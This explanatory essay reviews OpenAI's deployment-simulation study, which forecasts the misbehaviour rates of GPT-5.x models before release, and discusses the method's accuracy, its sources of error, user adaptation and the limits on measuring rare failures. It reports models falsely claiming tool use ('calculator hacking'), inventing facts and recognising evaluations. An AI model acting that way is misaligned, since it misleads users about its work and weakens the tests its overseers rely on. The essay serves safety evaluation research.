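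5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

If the developer changed a grader between the last two steps, nobody could tell a bad forecast from a change in grading. Keeping the graders fixed prevents this, but it doesn't make them accurate. If they raise the same false alarms before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though both are far from the true rate.

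Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, invented facts and false claims about using a tool. The sample left out business customers, programmers who reach the model through their own software, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the results may not hold for them.

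The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so they could not have fitted either set to the results. However, anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first set, from the less realistic simulation.

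### How good the forecasts were

The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict which misbehaviours would become more common. They compared it with "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had previously provoked misbehaviour and that OpenAI already used in its safety reports. The set covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases.

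| Correct direction of change | Deployment simulation | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| All rates | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The second row is the better guide for a developer, who can't know before release which rates will change a lot. The 54 per cent also includes three cases about extremist content that the researchers counted as wrong because the challenging prompts produced no failures from either model, and so gave no prediction. Without those cases, the simulation is right on 9 of the 10 large changes and the challenging prompts on 7. The simulation was right in all five cases where only one method was. If the methods were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in 32, though the cases are not fully independent.

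The simulation did less well against a simpler forecast, which assumes that every rate will stay the same as it was with the previous model. These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
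|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast was closer than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but it was no better overall on the registered score (p = 0.66), which gives most weight to errors on common misbehaviours. Its better forecast for lying about tools and its worse forecast for invented facts almost cancelled out. It also underpredicted calculator hacking 21-fold, which left it with the worse score overall.

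The simulation was closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This difference partly follows from how the groups are defined, because a forecast of no change is bound to do well where little changed.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, over all three releases. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast. Both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5. The largest error is a factor of 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the no-change forecast.

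The simulation estimated the rates of six of nine misbehaviours more accurately than the challenging prompts did (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmed, because they corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The predictions made before the release had given p = 0.13. The simulation is probably better than the challenging prompts, but it has not yet proved more accurate overall than assuming that nothing will change.

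### Splitting the error in two

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed. After the release, the researchers could separate the two by running GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had really had with GPT-5.4. The errors multiply:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / forecast).

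The first factor on the right measures the effect of the environment, since the model and the kind of conversation are the same in both rates being compared. The second measures the effect of the change in conversations. Suppose the forecast was 10 per 100,000, the simulation on new conversations gives 12, and the real rate is 30. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3, which is 2.5 from the environment multiplied by 1.2 from the conversations. The two effects can also cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

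The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment accounts for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking error. Chance can't explain that error, since 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the real rate and only three or four at the forecast rate. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the model in the simulation and in the product. They say they have since fixed this difference, and the next release will show whether that removes the error.

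The environment is hardest to copy when the model works with tools. A programming job can involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and websites that have since changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the results of commands in 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI staff. Another model, given a real session and a simulated one, mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give, once the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past results of similar commands and read-only network services.

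Outsiders can't use recent conversations, because developers keep them private. The team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 per cent of the time. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) add that errors were much larger for six misbehaviours connected with longer, tool-using work, which is rare in WildChat.

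### Fewer signs of a test

Because real people wrote the prompts, they look less like a test to the model. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 classified conversations involving GPT-5.2 as real use or evaluation. They labelled 5.38 per cent of real conversations as evaluations, and Williams and colleagues report 5.12 per cent for simulated conversations. The figure was 98.9 to 100 per cent in each group of traditional tests, which were often recognisable from exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the copies mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

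The match between 5.38 and 5.12 per cent is good evidence that the simulation adds few cues of its own, but it is weaker evidence about a new model, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. When a new model takes over, the earlier replies come from a different model, and the change of style may be a cue. Showing the new model pairs of real and simulated conversations, as the UK AI Security Institute did, would test this directly.

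GPT-5.2 also wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, in 0.018 per cent of real conversations and 0.007 per cent of simulated ones. With about 300,000 conversations of each kind, that is roughly 54 cases against 21. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the cases are far too few to distort most of the forecasts. Forecasts based on a random sample of conversations don't help with dangerous tasks that people seldom give a chatbot, such as sabotaging safety research, because the sample will hardly contain any.

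### Before-and-after claims

If a developer skips the simulation and compares misbehaviour in real use before and after a release, a fall after new safety training is weak evidence that the training worked. In the study, the rate of the median misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. A fall in Hurricane Debbie's winds was weak evidence for seeding for the same reason. The largest changes in misbehaviour are more convincing, because in the top quarter the changes between models exceeded the variation within a deployment.

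Some of the variation within a deployment may come from changes OpenAI made while the models were in use, which included updates to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation). In that case, the natural variation is smaller than it appears. But if the company tightened the instructions whenever a misbehaviour became more common, the updates may have hidden some of the natural variation. Counting error also adds to the variation. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, a week with 50,000 sampled replies would contain about five cases, and two such weeks would typically differ by about three cases even if the underlying rate had not changed.

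A before-and-after comparison and a simulation can disagree, as they did for sexual content. In real use, its rate rose by 24 per cent, from 88.7 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 110.2 with GPT-5.4, but in the simulation it fell from 100.3 to 92.1. The fall in the simulation suggests that changes in the conversations or in the product's settings caused the rise, which someone looking only at real use would attribute to the new model. For hateful content, both comparisons show an increase, by a factor of 2.2 in real use and 1.8 in the simulation.

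The simulated comparison is safer because an unrealistic environment affects both models, and much of the error cancels when one rate is divided by the other. The same idea can improve the forecast, much as dividing by forecast rain improved the estimate in Israel 4:

adjusted forecast = old model's real rate × (new model's simulated rate / old model's simulated rate).

For hateful content, the adjustment gives 17.8 × 25.1 / 14.3 = 31 per 100,000, which is closer to the real 39.0 than the original forecast of 25.1. Over the nine kinds of disallowed content, it reduces the typical error from a factor of 1.5 to 1.4, compared with 1.6 for the no-change forecast. Nine cases are too few to prove an advantage that small. The adjustment also could not correct a fault that affected only one of the models.

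Even this comparison measures the combined effect of every difference between two models, and a release usually includes many changes. To isolate one safety intervention, the developer has to run the new model with and without it on the same conversations. Randomly assigning users to the two versions after release would be better still, because both groups would use the model in the same weeks and under the same updates, and the measured effect would include any change in how people use the safer version. Detecting a fall from 20 to 10 cases per 100,000 with 80 per cent power would take about 240,000 independent replies from each version.

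### Users who adapt to the new model

Replaying old conversations assumes that people will ask the new model the same things in the same way. Economists had made a similar assumption about their forecasting models, which predicted the economy a few months ahead quite well. Governments therefore also used them to compare policies. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that success at forecasting gave no reason to trust these comparisons. He described the models in the form

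next state of the economy = F(current state, policy, θ, chance),

where θ stands for fixed numbers estimated from past data. Those numbers summarise how people decide what to buy and produce, which depends partly on the policies they expect. When the policy changes, their decisions change, and so does θ.

One of his examples is consumer spending. Suppose people spend 90 per cent of any income they expect to last and save whatever they regard as temporary. If lasting and temporary differences contribute equally to the variation in income, each extra £100 of income in the data will go with £45 of extra spending. This relation forecasts spending well as long as the mixture stays the same. But if the government announces a permanent tax cut of £100, people will spend £90 more, and if it announces a single payment, they will spend almost none of it.

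Old conversations likewise record people who had adapted to the old model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured what a replay can miss. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to different image generators and asked them to reproduce a target picture in ten attempts. People with DALL-E 3 came closer than people with the older DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 produced only 51 per cent of this improvement. The rest came from the way DALL-E 3's users wrote their prompts, which were 24 per cent longer on average. The split is imprecise (p = 0.024 for the users' part), and the experiment measured image quality, not misbehaviour. But it shows that even a perfectly faithful replay can miss a large part of a new model's effect.

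People also adapt to chatbots. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 WildChat users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and found that the variety in how they phrased requests changed after the switch. The users chose to switch, so the new model may not be the only cause. If a new model prompts a period of experimenting, forecasts checked in its first weeks may not hold later. OpenAI measured GPT-5.4 from the second week after release to the end of the third.

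In OpenAI's study, changes in the conversations threw the forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5, so adaptation probably did not ruin them. But the models were closely related, and Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same result after a large change in what a model can do. Their simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would respond. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

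The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. This should help with changes that would happen even without the release, since prompts vary over time and between regions and groups of users, as *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes. It doesn't account for how users adapt to the new model, because even yesterday's conversations were with the old one. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) proposes including users' adaptation in the definition of the effect, but measuring that effect requires letting some people use the new model.

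### Stable models and corrected releases

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical treatment of predictions that change what they predict. Their example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Write D(θ) for the data that appear after someone puts model θ into use. A model θ* is stable if

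θ* minimises the average error on D(θ*).

In words, no other model would do better on the data that this model's own use produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged.

Suppose that 10 per cent of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises the default rate by half a point because the bank charges more interest. If the bank predicts 10 per cent, 15 per cent will default. If it then predicts 15 per cent, 17.5 per cent will default, and with further updates the prediction approaches 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, the prediction is exactly right and the bank has no reason to change it. If each point of predicted risk added more than one point of real risk, the updates would move away from the stable value.

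A stable model is not necessarily the best one. If the bank predicted no risk, only 10 per cent would default. That prediction would be wrong, but its average squared error would be 0.10, lower than the stable prediction's 0.16, because the outcomes would be less uncertain. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

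Repeated deployment simulation could create such an echo chamber. If a model answers medical questions badly and people stop asking them, replayed conversations will contain few medical questions and few bad medical answers. A developer who retrains the model on whatever failures appear may eventually find no reason to change it further, even though it is still bad at medicine. If a later model improves enough to bring those users back, its failures will come from questions that the forecast hardly covered.

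A forecast can also change the release it describes. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to strict public health measures and then looks too pessimistic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that results from such simulations have already informed safeguards and release decisions. Suppose a simulation predicts 40 cases of unwanted behaviour per 100,000, the developer adds a filter, and users then see 10. The original forecast may still have been correct for the model without the filter.

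Acting only on alarming forecasts also distorts the method's track record. Suppose every misbehaviour has a true rate of 20 per 100,000, and each forecast is either 10 or 40 at random. If the developer adds safeguards wherever the forecast is 40, the misbehaviours left alone all have a forecast of 10 and a true rate of 20. The method then seems to underestimate systematically, although it was equally likely to overestimate by the same factor.

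The developer can avoid this by simulating the final version, with its safeguards, and freezing a second forecast to compare with real use. To check the first forecast, the developer can later run the version without safeguards on conversations from after the release, without exposing any users to it. The final GPT-5.4 forecasts can't have influenced the decision to release the model, because the researchers made them after the release.

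### Why rare disasters stay out of reach

If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has a 9.5 per cent chance of producing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 30 million simulated conversations. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

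Checking a forecast also requires someone to notice the failures. Williams and colleagues found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, and concluded that none occurred more often than about 3 times per 100,000 replies. This assumes that their automatic search catches anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The main evidence is that a retrospective search would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but calculator hacking was fairly common. False alarms are also a problem for very rare failures. If a grader wrongly flags one reply in 100,000, it will raise 100 false alarms for each real instance of a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies.

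Sampling risky conversations more heavily can help. If the 1 per cent of conversations that look most dangerous contained every failure, the developer could simulate 300,000 conversations instead of 30 million and correct the estimated rate by weighting. But this requires knowing where the failures will occur. Replaying old conversations may never produce a failure that depends on a tool or ability the old model lacked. OpenAI therefore still relies on adversarial tests for such failures. These tests can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen, and models may easily recognise them as tests.
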